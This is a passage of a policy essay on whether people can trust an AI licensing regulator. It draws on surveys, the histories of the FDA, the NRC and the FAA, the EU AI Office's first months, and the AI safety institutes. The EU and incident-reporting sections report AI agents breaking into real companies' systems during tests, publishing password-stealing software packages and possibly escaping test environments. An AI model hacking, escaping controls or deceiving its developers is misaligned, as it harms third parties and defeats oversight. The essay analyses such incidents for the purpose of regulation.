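Solution aversion predicts that people who distrust government will see less danger in AI. Among the public as a whole, they saw more in both studies, with correlations between trust in government and perceived risk of about −0.3. Distrustful people seem to expect the worst of AI, as they do of other things. But among Americans with equal trust in companies and AI technologies, those who trusted government more saw slightly more danger. The numbers in the table imply this, because the effect of trust in government shrinks from 0.23 to 0.16 once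 perceived risk is included. Solution aversion would produce this smaller pattern, but other causes could too.

The evidence for an indirect effect is stronger for trust in companies. Controlling for perceived risk cuts its effect on support for slowing AI by about half and removes its effect on support for bans. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in the private sector may matter mainly because it affects how risky people think AI is. The influence could also run the other way, since people who come to fear AI may think worse of the companies that build it. An experiment like Campbell and Kay's could test the direction by describing either a federal licence or a market remedy to people, then asking them how likely an AI catastrophe is. If their answers depended on the remedy described, beliefs about risk would partly reflect trust.

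### Experts and officials

The strong claim is most plausible for people who work on AI policy. Most people have never thought about who would run an AI licensing office, but lobbyists and congressional aides have watched agencies for years and have firm opinions about them. Kahan's result also suggests that expertise may strengthen the influence of prior loyalties rather than weaken it.

Lundgren and Tallberg used 1,632 respondents with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job as a rough substitute for AI policy experts. Their preference for government over firms was about nine points stronger than that of people with none of these traits, and their preference for safety over innovation was about eight points weaker. This fits the strong claim, under which an elite would have stronger views about who should be in charge and weaker ones about danger. But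 these respondents were not necessarily AI policy experts, and the comparison doesn't show whether their trust in government explains the difference.

Surveys of specialists have measured trust without comparing it with beliefs about risk. The political scientist Baobao Zhang and her colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and found high trust in international and scientific organisations and low trust in militaries. Pew's 2025 survey of American AI experts found that just over half had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. But more of them worried that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far, so distrust of government did not lead most of these experts to oppose rules.

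Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Democrats supported regulation more strongly in both years, but Republican officials had moved towards majority support by 2023. Republicans are unlikely to have gained trust in the federal government between the surveys, when Biden was president, so the change probably came from what they had learned about AI.

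A better test would show specialists versions of one licensing bill, randomly varying who runs the office and the chance of catastrophe they should assume without the bill. Researchers could then compare how much each variation changes support. They would first have to ask for each person's own estimate of that chance, since some will refuse to reason from a number they find absurd. They would also have to promise anonymity, since a lobbyist whose employer could read the answers would have the same reason to choose them carefully as the firms that wrote to Newsom.

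## The record of past regulators as evidence

Surveys show what people expect of regulators, but not whether those expectations are reasonable. In Ruth and Daniel's dispute, the number to estimate is q, the chance that the licensing office makes the rule work. The obvious evidence is the record of agencies that already check dangerous products. People arguing about AI mostly cite three U.S. agencies: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for drugs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft.

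### Drugs

In September 1960 an American company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961 doctors had connected the drug with severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples to try on patients.

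Congress responded in 1962 with a law that made companies prove that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe. The law also gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed its deadline for deciding. Thalidomide is weaker support for this law than people often assume. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, pointed out that the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the older rules. The episode is good evidence for safety reviews and for supervising trials, but not for requiring proof that a drug works, which was the part of the law that Peltzman wanted to evaluate. He did so in four steps:

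1. He built a model of how many new chemical entities (drugs with a formula never sold before) companies introduced each year from 1948 to 1962, based on prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed.
2. He used the model to predict what would have happened without the law. It gave about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.
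3. He valued the missing drugs at what buyers would have paid for them above their price, and subtracted the money that buyers no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work.
4. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

His own checks suggest that the law did keep out some poor drugs. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Annual waste on new drugs fell from $17.3 million to $3.4 million. He calculated that even eliminating the waste would not have made up for the drugs that never appeared.

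Peltzman's estimate of the loss depends heavily on his model's prediction of 41 new drugs a year. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, but it is based on only 15 yearly observations. Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain. The American market received 1.13 times as many new drugs as the British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That implies a loss of about 54 percent, compared with the model's 66 percent for the same years. He thought the British comparison understated the loss, because British companies also sold in America and might drop a drug that was too expensive to get approved there.

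The estimate leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman discussed in a longer study. It also assumes that what people buy shows what a drug is worth. If a patient with a cold takes a useless pill, recovers anyway and buys the same pill next winter, Peltzman's method treats the second purchase as a sign that the pill was good value.

The libertarian magazine Reason made Peltzman's findings sound more dramatic. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) said the law cost $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented, but Peltzman's 1973 article had measured what buyers would have paid. When the study was new, Reason had predicted that the FDA's defenders would reject the study's premises, such as the idea that consumers can judge whether a drug works. They had some grounds to do so, because by 1984 a review of older products had led the FDA to judge about 1,050 of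 3,443 ineffective for their claimed uses. Many of these were combinations or copies rather than the new formulas Peltzman concentrated on, so the review doesn't refute him, but it suggests that useless drugs were a real problem.

Later researchers have mostly studied whether the FDA should be faster or less strict in particular ways. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals sped up. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices enough to outweigh the harm to innovation, and that the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. The vaccines still went through trials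 with tens of thousands of volunteers. None of these studies estimates what would happen without an FDA, and the faster approvals after 1992 suggest that some of the delay came from having too few reviewers.

### Nuclear power

People who fear over-regulation often cite nuclear power. Our World in Data puts deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 25 per terawatt-hour of electricity for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so it prevents nearly 200 deaths a year if it replaces coal and a little over 20 if it replaces gas. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. American companies cancelled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Nuclear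 Regulatory Commission authorised no new construction from 1979 until 2012.

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) say that removing the regulatory barriers to cheap nuclear power would probably have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. They make the claim in passing, and it depends on how much of nuclear power's cost was due to regulation. After 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly and interest rates rose, so companies were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates found that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Regulators may have caused some of these costs by changing requirements during construction. But South Korea also regulated its reactors, and its construction costs fell over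 time. The US government also helped the American industry by capping its liability for accidents.

The death rate from nuclear power is a poor guide to how much regulation reactors need. Critics cite it as proof that the rules were excessive, but it comes from reactors that companies built under those rules. Chernobyl is a warning about running a reactor without an independent regulator able to stop it, although its design also differed from American ones. The death rate also leaves out the risk that civilian nuclear programmes help countries build weapons.

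In the model of Ruth and Daniel's dispute, nuclear power shows how a strict rule can have a failure harm, h, above zero even if nobody is corrupt. When regulation stops a safer technology, people keep using a more dangerous one. The AI equivalent would be a licence so hard to get that careful developers give up and careless ones abroad take their place.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 risk of death per boarding in 1968–77 and a 1 in 13.7 million risk in 2018–22. American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Supporters of an AI regulator can point out that these improvements happened in one of the world's most heavily regulated industries.

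These figures compare aviation with its own past, not with an unregulated industry. Jet engines, radar and flight simulators also made flying safer, and airlines had commercial reasons to adopt them because frightened passengers stay away. The death rate also leaves out the higher fares that resulted from the rules and the aircraft that nobody built because of them. Still, other countries' regulators and airlines copied American practice, much of which came from investigations that made crash findings public. A company worried about lawsuits might not have published them.

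Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its MCAS software relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Faulty readings triggered it before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people in total.

The FAA had long let Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 of them. The FAA left the safety assessment that covered MCAS to Boeing. Boeing then made the system much more powerful than its early documents described, and key FAA officials didn't know. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of some 45 years. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after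 the first.

Supporters of regulation can blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on an agency that gave its job to the company it was supposed to check, while public choice economists can cite them as an example of the regulatory capture they expect. The FAA had delegated most certification work for decades while the death rate fell, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. More specifically, too few FAA staff understood the plane's flight control system well enough to question Boeing. A small government office that reads the results of AI companies' tests of their own models could have the same problem.

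The MAX also shows that a weak regulator can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. Airlines and regulators in other countries relied on the FAA's certificate and might have checked the plane more carefully without it. Newsom raised the same worry when he vetoed SB 1047, warning of a "false sense of security."

### How the choice of cases decides the verdict

Suppose someone estimates q as the share of successes among four episodes, counting thalidomide and the fall in air deaths as successes and the 1962 drug law and nuclear power as failures. That gives 0.5, which is above the 0.375 that Ruth and Daniel need to support the bill if they put the risk at 10 percent. But if the 737 MAX persuades them to count aviation as a failure, the figure falls to 0.25 and they should oppose it. Someone who considers only nuclear power and the 1962 drug law gets zero, and someone who considers only thalidomide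 and the fall in air deaths gets one.

People also rarely choose their examples of regulators at random. A regulator becomes famous by preventing a disaster, causing a scandal or stifling an industry. Agencies that inspect lifts or dams adequately for fifty years seldom appear in essays about AI. The progressive Zero Trust programme took drug approval as its model, while libertarians have cited the agency responsible for it as a warning since the 1970s.

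A fairer method would list every federal safety agency, decide beforehand what counts as success, and estimate what would have happened without each agency. People would still disagree over how many delayed drugs are as bad as one disaster like thalidomide.

### Why the lessons transfer badly to AI

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so if a new rule halves the accident rate, the improvement will show up in the statistics. A catastrophe from AI might happen only once. Ruth's 10 percent risk over thirty years is about 0.35 percent a year. If the licensing office halved the thirty-year risk, the chance of getting through the first five years without a catastrophe would be about 99.1 percent, compared with 98.3 percent without the office. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore give her almost no evidence about whether the office was working.

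Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem, because meltdowns are rare. Engineers estimated the risk by working out how pumps, valves and operators could fail together. A 1975 study for the NRC put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, there had been at least five meltdowns in roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 in 3,000. The comparison is loose because the study covered only American designs, but the engineers may still have been too optimistic, even though they understood their machines far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

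AI also changes faster than the products these agencies handle. The 737 MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months. An AI regulator might still be testing a model when its successor comes out, and might have to invent new tests for each new model.

The record of the FDA or FAA should therefore change q less than either side suggests, but none of this shows that an AI regulator would fail. The lack of accidents to learn from is a problem for companies and customers as well as officials.

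### Cochrane's argument against regulating ahead of harm

In a 2024 essay, the economist John Cochrane argued that governments should not regulate AI in advance to prevent social and political harm. He says nobody foresaw the most important effects of new technologies, from the printing press to the internet, and that attempts to steer them were often misguided or harmful. He argues that regulators lack the information they need and are open to capture, and that rules on AI that produces speech could become censorship. He expects fears of mass unemployment to prove wrong, as they have before. He would rely on competition, the rule of law and stronger democratic institutions, and deal with problems as they appear.

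Winter and Bullock agree that governments predict technology badly. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. Personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete, while the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better. *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises similar concerns and proposes that regulators first demonstrate that a problem exists, with evidence that it is substantial and usually systemic rather than a few isolated examples. It borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency to describe rules that skip this step.

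The argument is strongest against attempts to manage how AI will change jobs, politics or culture. A commission on printing in 1460 would hardly have predicted the Reformation, and its rules would probably have protected the scribes. But a regulator doesn't always have to foresee a harm to prevent it. Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she could withhold approval until the company showed that the drug was safe.

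There is also a precedent for acting before any accident. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for combining DNA from different species. The National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines the next year and relaxed them as the experiments proved safe. Biotechnology still grew into a large industry. Cochrane's defenders can reply that the danger proved small, so the precautions may have achieved nothing. But the precautions imposed little burden, and officials loosened them when the evidence changed, which critics of regulation say seldom happens.

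Cochrane's history also includes only technologies that people survived. It is some evidence that new technologies are usually less dangerous than people fear, but it can't show that waiting is safe for a technology that could kill most people the first time it goes wrong. Even CEI says existential risks may need more aggressive solutions if somebody shows that the risks are large enough. Winter and Bullock point out that almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They propose that governments avoid detailed rules for now but spend heavily on expert staff, access to information and flexible legal powers, so that they can act competently if they have to.

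An office that has studied AI for five years will know more than one that Congress creates in a panic, which answers much of Cochrane's complaint about ignorance. Expertise does less to answer his doubts about motives, because the imaginary official in Dean Ball's example also had an expert office and flexible powers when the teachers' unions lobbied. Someone could also accept all of Cochrane's doubts and still favour a pause, because a pause leaves less to officials' judgement.

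### The EU AI Office's first months

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate the most capable AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers don't need the Office's permission to release these models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use these powers at 36 staff, fewer than the FAA had supervising Boeing.

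The AI Office acted quickly at first. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the Office sent to developers of general-purpose models on August 24. The Office also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, but that officials had so far only asked for information and had not found a breach of the rules. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. On November 6 the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

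In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents. The companies' reports had given the Commission no overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

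The Office's authority over such incidents is also uncertain. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts doubted how far the EU's powers reached. Some lawyers say the law covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Courts have not yet decided the question.

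Enforcement also faces political limits. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to test leading models because the United States had briefly blocked their export. An EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement, and the AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit said the unit needed many more people and much more technical expertise. ZDFheute also reports that the Office had sent more than 30 requests for information and that any case could take months or years. Since December 2, the Office has also shared responsibility for enforcing a ban on apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

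Four months of questions is too short a record to judge whether the Office works, but the Office was willing to question the leading developers within weeks of gaining its powers. Its dependence on the press for information is a bad sign, though the duty that should have kept it informed has gaps that its staff can't fix on their own.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation where Winter and Bullock work, explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* why this duty is weaker than it sounds. Legislators defined "serious incident" for AI products with a specific purpose, and kept that definition when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The definition covers deaths, serious harm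 to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An attack on a website that damages no physical object may not count. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

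LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, a more charitable explanation than concealment. It suggests clearer definitions, a duty to report near misses, and perhaps protection from penalties for companies that report, as in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA have received some protection from punishment. The system collects reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes. AI regulators could learn from near misses too, which would partly meet CEI's demand for evidence before rules.

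California's SB 53 has a narrower reporting duty. Developers must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The law's catastrophic-risk category covers only harm involving 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if they judge that this materially increases catastrophic risk. They would often not have to report an agent that escaped its test environment and hacked a company. LawAI recommends requiring reports of such events whether or not anyone is hurt, and giving the state power to investigate them.

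### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the 2023 summit. Neither can stop a company from releasing a model, and both depend largely on companies' cooperation. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet let the British institute test their models before release, despite promising to.

Access then improved. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, though they published the results afterwards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that it had fixed them within a business day. It also said that the British institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Companies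 have a reason to praise testers they cooperate with, but these were specific flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed. That is good evidence that a government office can attract capable testers, contrary to the claim that officials will always know too little.

The institutes' independence is less certain. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus away from issues such as bias, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The head of the American institute had already left. A new administration can redirect such an office without asking Congress, and companies can usually refuse testing. The institutes' record therefore supports trust in officials' competence more than in their ability to resist companies or presidents.

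### What would count as success or failure

The absence of a catastrophe can't be the measure, because an office that did nothing would probably look just as good for years. A better test would use events that happen often enough to count, with people on both sides agreeing beforehand on what they would accept. For the AI Office, the following could be checked by the end of 2028:

- **Reporting.** Companies tell the Office about nearly every serious incident before journalists do. If the press is still its main source for some cases, the reporting system has failed.
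- **Independent findings.** The Office's own tests find dangerous behaviour that a developer missed, and the developer changes the model as a result.
- **Use of power.** At least once, the Office makes a large developer do something that it resists, and a court upholds the order. A long record of requests with no consequences would support Daniel's expectation.
- **Cost.** The Office finishes its inquiries in months rather than years. If companies keep withholding safe models from Europe, that would support the nuclear comparison.
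- **Fairness.** Small developers don't wait longer than large ones for the same decision, unless their models really are harder to assess.

Ruth would probably look first at independent findings and Daniel at fairness. Carpenter's work on neutral regulators showed that a difference in waiting times does not by itself prove capture, so Daniel would have to check whether the gap remained among companies with equally good safety evidence.

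## Whether evidence can change how far people trust institutions

Suppose Congress creates the licensing office over Daniel's objections, and he agrees to judge it by its results. He first gives it a 0.2 chance of working, and he will support it only if that rises above 0.375. The number of successes needed to persuade him depends on how he interprets each one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a probability of 0.375 means odds of 0.6. Each success multiplies Daniel's odds that the office is good by the probability of a success under a good office divided by the probability of one under a bad office.

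- If he thinks each success is twice as likely under a good office, the first takes his odds to 0.5 and the second to 1, a chance of 0.5. He now supports the office.
- If he thinks each success is only 1.1 times as likely, nine successes leave him at 0.371, and he needs a tenth.

Daniel might choose 1.1 because he thinks a captured office would also sometimes block a dangerous model, as long as it came from a small company. He and Ruth could agree about every model the office blocked and still disagree about what a bad office would have done in its place, which the record doesn't show.

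The same event can push two people's trust in an institution further apart, even when both reason correctly from their own assumptions. Suppose a regulatory office fines a start-up for hiding test results. Ruth thinks a good office is twice as likely to do this as one that protects big companies, so her probability that the office is good rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Daniel thinks an office that protects big companies is twice as likely to do it as a good one, so his probability falls from 0.2 to 0.11.

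Failures are often stronger evidence than successes. If a good office handles 99 percent of cases well and a bad one handles 90 percent well, each success multiplies the odds that an office is good by 1.1, while each failure divides them by ten. It therefore takes 25 successes to make up for one failure.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that bad news lowers people's trust more than good news raises it. He and his colleagues gave about 100 participants 45 imaginary pieces of news about how managers ran a nuclear power plant, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report a re-analysis of the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average,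 while good news raised it by 3.07. News of falsified records lowered trust the most, and news that a local board had the authority to close the plant raised it the most.

Slovic's explanation was that bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas nobody notices a day when a plant runs safely. But his participants were predicting their reactions to invented news about an industry many people already disliked.

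Eiser and White tested whether dislike of an industry affects how people respond to news about it. They told people that the same 12 events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had a larger effect than good news for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. The pattern was similar for food additives: bad news about colourings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked colourings, and good news about vitamins tended to outweigh bad news.

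Other researchers have also found that earlier opinions matter. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good, and they examined how far people's existing beliefs explained this. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which covers two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, found that both the news and people's initial trust made a difference.

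The kind of news also affects how much trust changes. Eiser and White distinguished single events, such as an accident, from policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. The table gives the average size of the change in trust, whether trust rose or fell.

| | Good policy | Good event | Bad policy | Bad event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data (maximum 7) | 3.64 | 2.50 | 4.35 | 5.10 |
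| New study of about 36 people (maximum 3) | 1.69 | 0.83 | 1.68 | 1.55 |

In the new study, a good policy raised trust about as much as a bad one lowered it, and twice as much as a single good event did. The study was small, but it suggests that an AI office would gain more trust by promising to publish all its test results than by announcing that it had caught one dangerous model.

### After real accidents

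Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to new ones, but people's attitudes before the accident still strongly predicted their attitudes after it. Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist found a similar pattern in Switzerland, where they surveyed people about five months before the Fukushima accident of 2011 and again just after it. Trust fell, but people who had trusted the industry more beforehand still tended to trust it more.

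A modest shift in public opinion can still change policy. If support for nuclear power falls from 52 to 46 percent, it loses its majority even though only a few people have changed their minds. After Fukushima, public opposition led the German government to close all its nuclear plants, according to IPS Journal.

Trust fell more sharply in the financial crisis, when the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in banks dropped from 41 percent in 2007 to 22 percent in 2009, according to Gallup. Ten years after the crisis began, it was still well below its 2007 level. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared countries and found that confidence in governments and banks fell most where unemployment had risen most. This suggests that people were judging institutions partly by the state of the economy. An AI regulator might likewise lose public trust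 during a recession it had nothing to do with.

### People who changed their minds

Most participants in the AI debate have never announced a change of view. Those who have usually gave reasons, so a reader can ask whether their trust, their estimate of the danger or the proposed policy had changed.

Daniel Kokotajlo lost trust in his employer, OpenAI, and in one type of AI regulation, but he still backed other rules that he thought could work. He wrote that he left the company after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He had joined because he already thought the technology could be dangerous. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, he gave another reason for leaving. The policies then under discussion relied on tests of each model followed by safeguards, and he thought the big companies would capture such rules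 and escape the restrictions. "My disillusionment about this is part of why I left OpenAI," he wrote. He liked the idea of a pause partly because it would be harder to capture, but he thought some more complicated proposals were better and more politically feasible.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left. He described them as "individually giving up", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. But Jan Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever started his own company. Whatever they had concluded about OpenAI, they had not given up on AI companies in general. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, however, concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that no company could be relied on to govern itself.

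Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved away from state control. The programmer Simon Willison calls him an early proponent of government regulation of the training of large models. In 2019 Clark had been at OpenAI when it held back part of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, looked back on that decision and wrote that he was now at odds with licensing, a worldwide pause and new bureaucracies. He gave several reasons:

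- The misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly years later, with much better models, and so far they had mattered less than he expected.
- By his generous estimates, the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from $100,000 to $500 in five years, so rules could not have kept it out of people's hands.
- Governments seldom give back power. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote, and he pointed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent effect on reactor construction.

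In the model of Ruth and Daniel's dispute, Clark's first reason lowers p, at least in the near term, his second lowers r, and his third raises h. Only the third concerns trust in government, and it is based on old history rather than on anything officials had recently done. Clark still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do, and he admitted that "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

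In June 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for much stricter AI regulation than the company had previously backed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had supported transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability he thought could disrupt banks and infrastructure. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside testing and government power to block a model's release.

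Amodei's estimate of the danger had changed, or at least his confidence in it. His trust in the government can hardly have risen, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier, and he wanted safeguards against political favouritism. He also trusted regulators less in other fields. For drugs developed with AI, he worried more that agencies would be too slow than that they would miss a danger. His example is strong evidence against the idea that trust decides everyone's position, though Anthropic could also gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

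Dean Ball's change of position had more to do with the policy. He was a prominent critic of SB 1047, but in 2025 he called its successor, SB 53, a "victory for reasonable voices", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. SB 53 had no equivalent of SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. California Assembly staff wrote that legislators had also dropped a planned audit requirement in response to opponents.

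Ball did not become more trusting in general. He told 80,000 Hours that he was sceptical of regulation and also concerned about where AI might lead, but that his big worry was locking in poor rules. In a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, hosted by Liron Shapira, he doubted that a new regulatory regime could work without side effects. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, so the company's interests may affect what he says from now on.

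Some Republicans also changed their position when the policy choice changed. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes how, in 2025, the prospect of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation made people on the right nervous about what might go wrong. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill containing the ban, said she had not known it was there and that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

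None of these people said that a regulator had earned more of their trust by doing its job well. When an institution's conduct changed someone's trust in it, as with OpenAI, that trust fell. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who came to distrust government less when he joined an AI lab, did so because of what he learned about the labs, not about the government. This fits Slovic's asymmetry, but the sample is biased, because someone who resigns in protest is more likely to publish an explanation than someone who is slowly reassured.

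### Agreeing on a test in advance

Ruth and Daniel could avoid arguing about the licensing office's record by agreeing how to interpret it before the office has one. Suppose they choose five checks like those for the EU's AI Office, such as whether the licensing office finds a dangerous ability that a developer missed. They agree that a good office has a 60 percent chance of passing each check and a bad office has a 20 percent chance. Each pass then triples the odds that the office is good, and each failure halves them.

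| Checks passed | Daniel's trust afterwards | Ruth's trust afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | Both oppose the office |
| 2 of 5 | 0.22 | 0.63 | They disagree |
| 3 of 5 | 0.63 | 0.91 | Both support the office |

The table assumes that the checks are independent. In practice one good director might explain three passes, which would then be weaker evidence.

If Daniel and Ruth can't agree on the 60 and 20 percent, each can still forecast the results of the checks. With those figures, Daniel should give the office a 28 percent chance of passing each check, and Ruth 44 percent. If Daniel also says 44 percent, he either trusts the office more than he claims or thinks a bad office would pass easily. In the second case, they need a harder check.

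Forecasting doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had people worried about AI and sceptics examine each other's arguments for weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' stayed near 0.1 percent. Those questions concerned events decades away, though. Forecasts about a regulatory office could be checked sooner, since its first court case might come within two years.

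Expiry dates address Clark's point about the ratchet. If a review after five years would close a failed office, cutting the harm of failure from three points to one, the trust needed at a 10 percent risk would fall from 0.375 to about 0.17. Daniel, whose trust is 0.2, would then support the office without trusting it more.

Whether an expiry date can make people trust a law more depends on whether legislators would let a bad law expire. Congress has renewed Section 702, a surveillance power with an expiry date, several times despite documented misuse by the FBI. The law that lets the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees is a more encouraging example. It expires every five years, and at each renewal the agency accepts targets for how quickly it will review drugs. But the agency negotiates those targets with the industry, and they mostly measure speed, so a progressive would worry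 about the industry's influence. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled air fares, in 1985, so Clark was too pessimistic when he guaranteed that governments would not return power.

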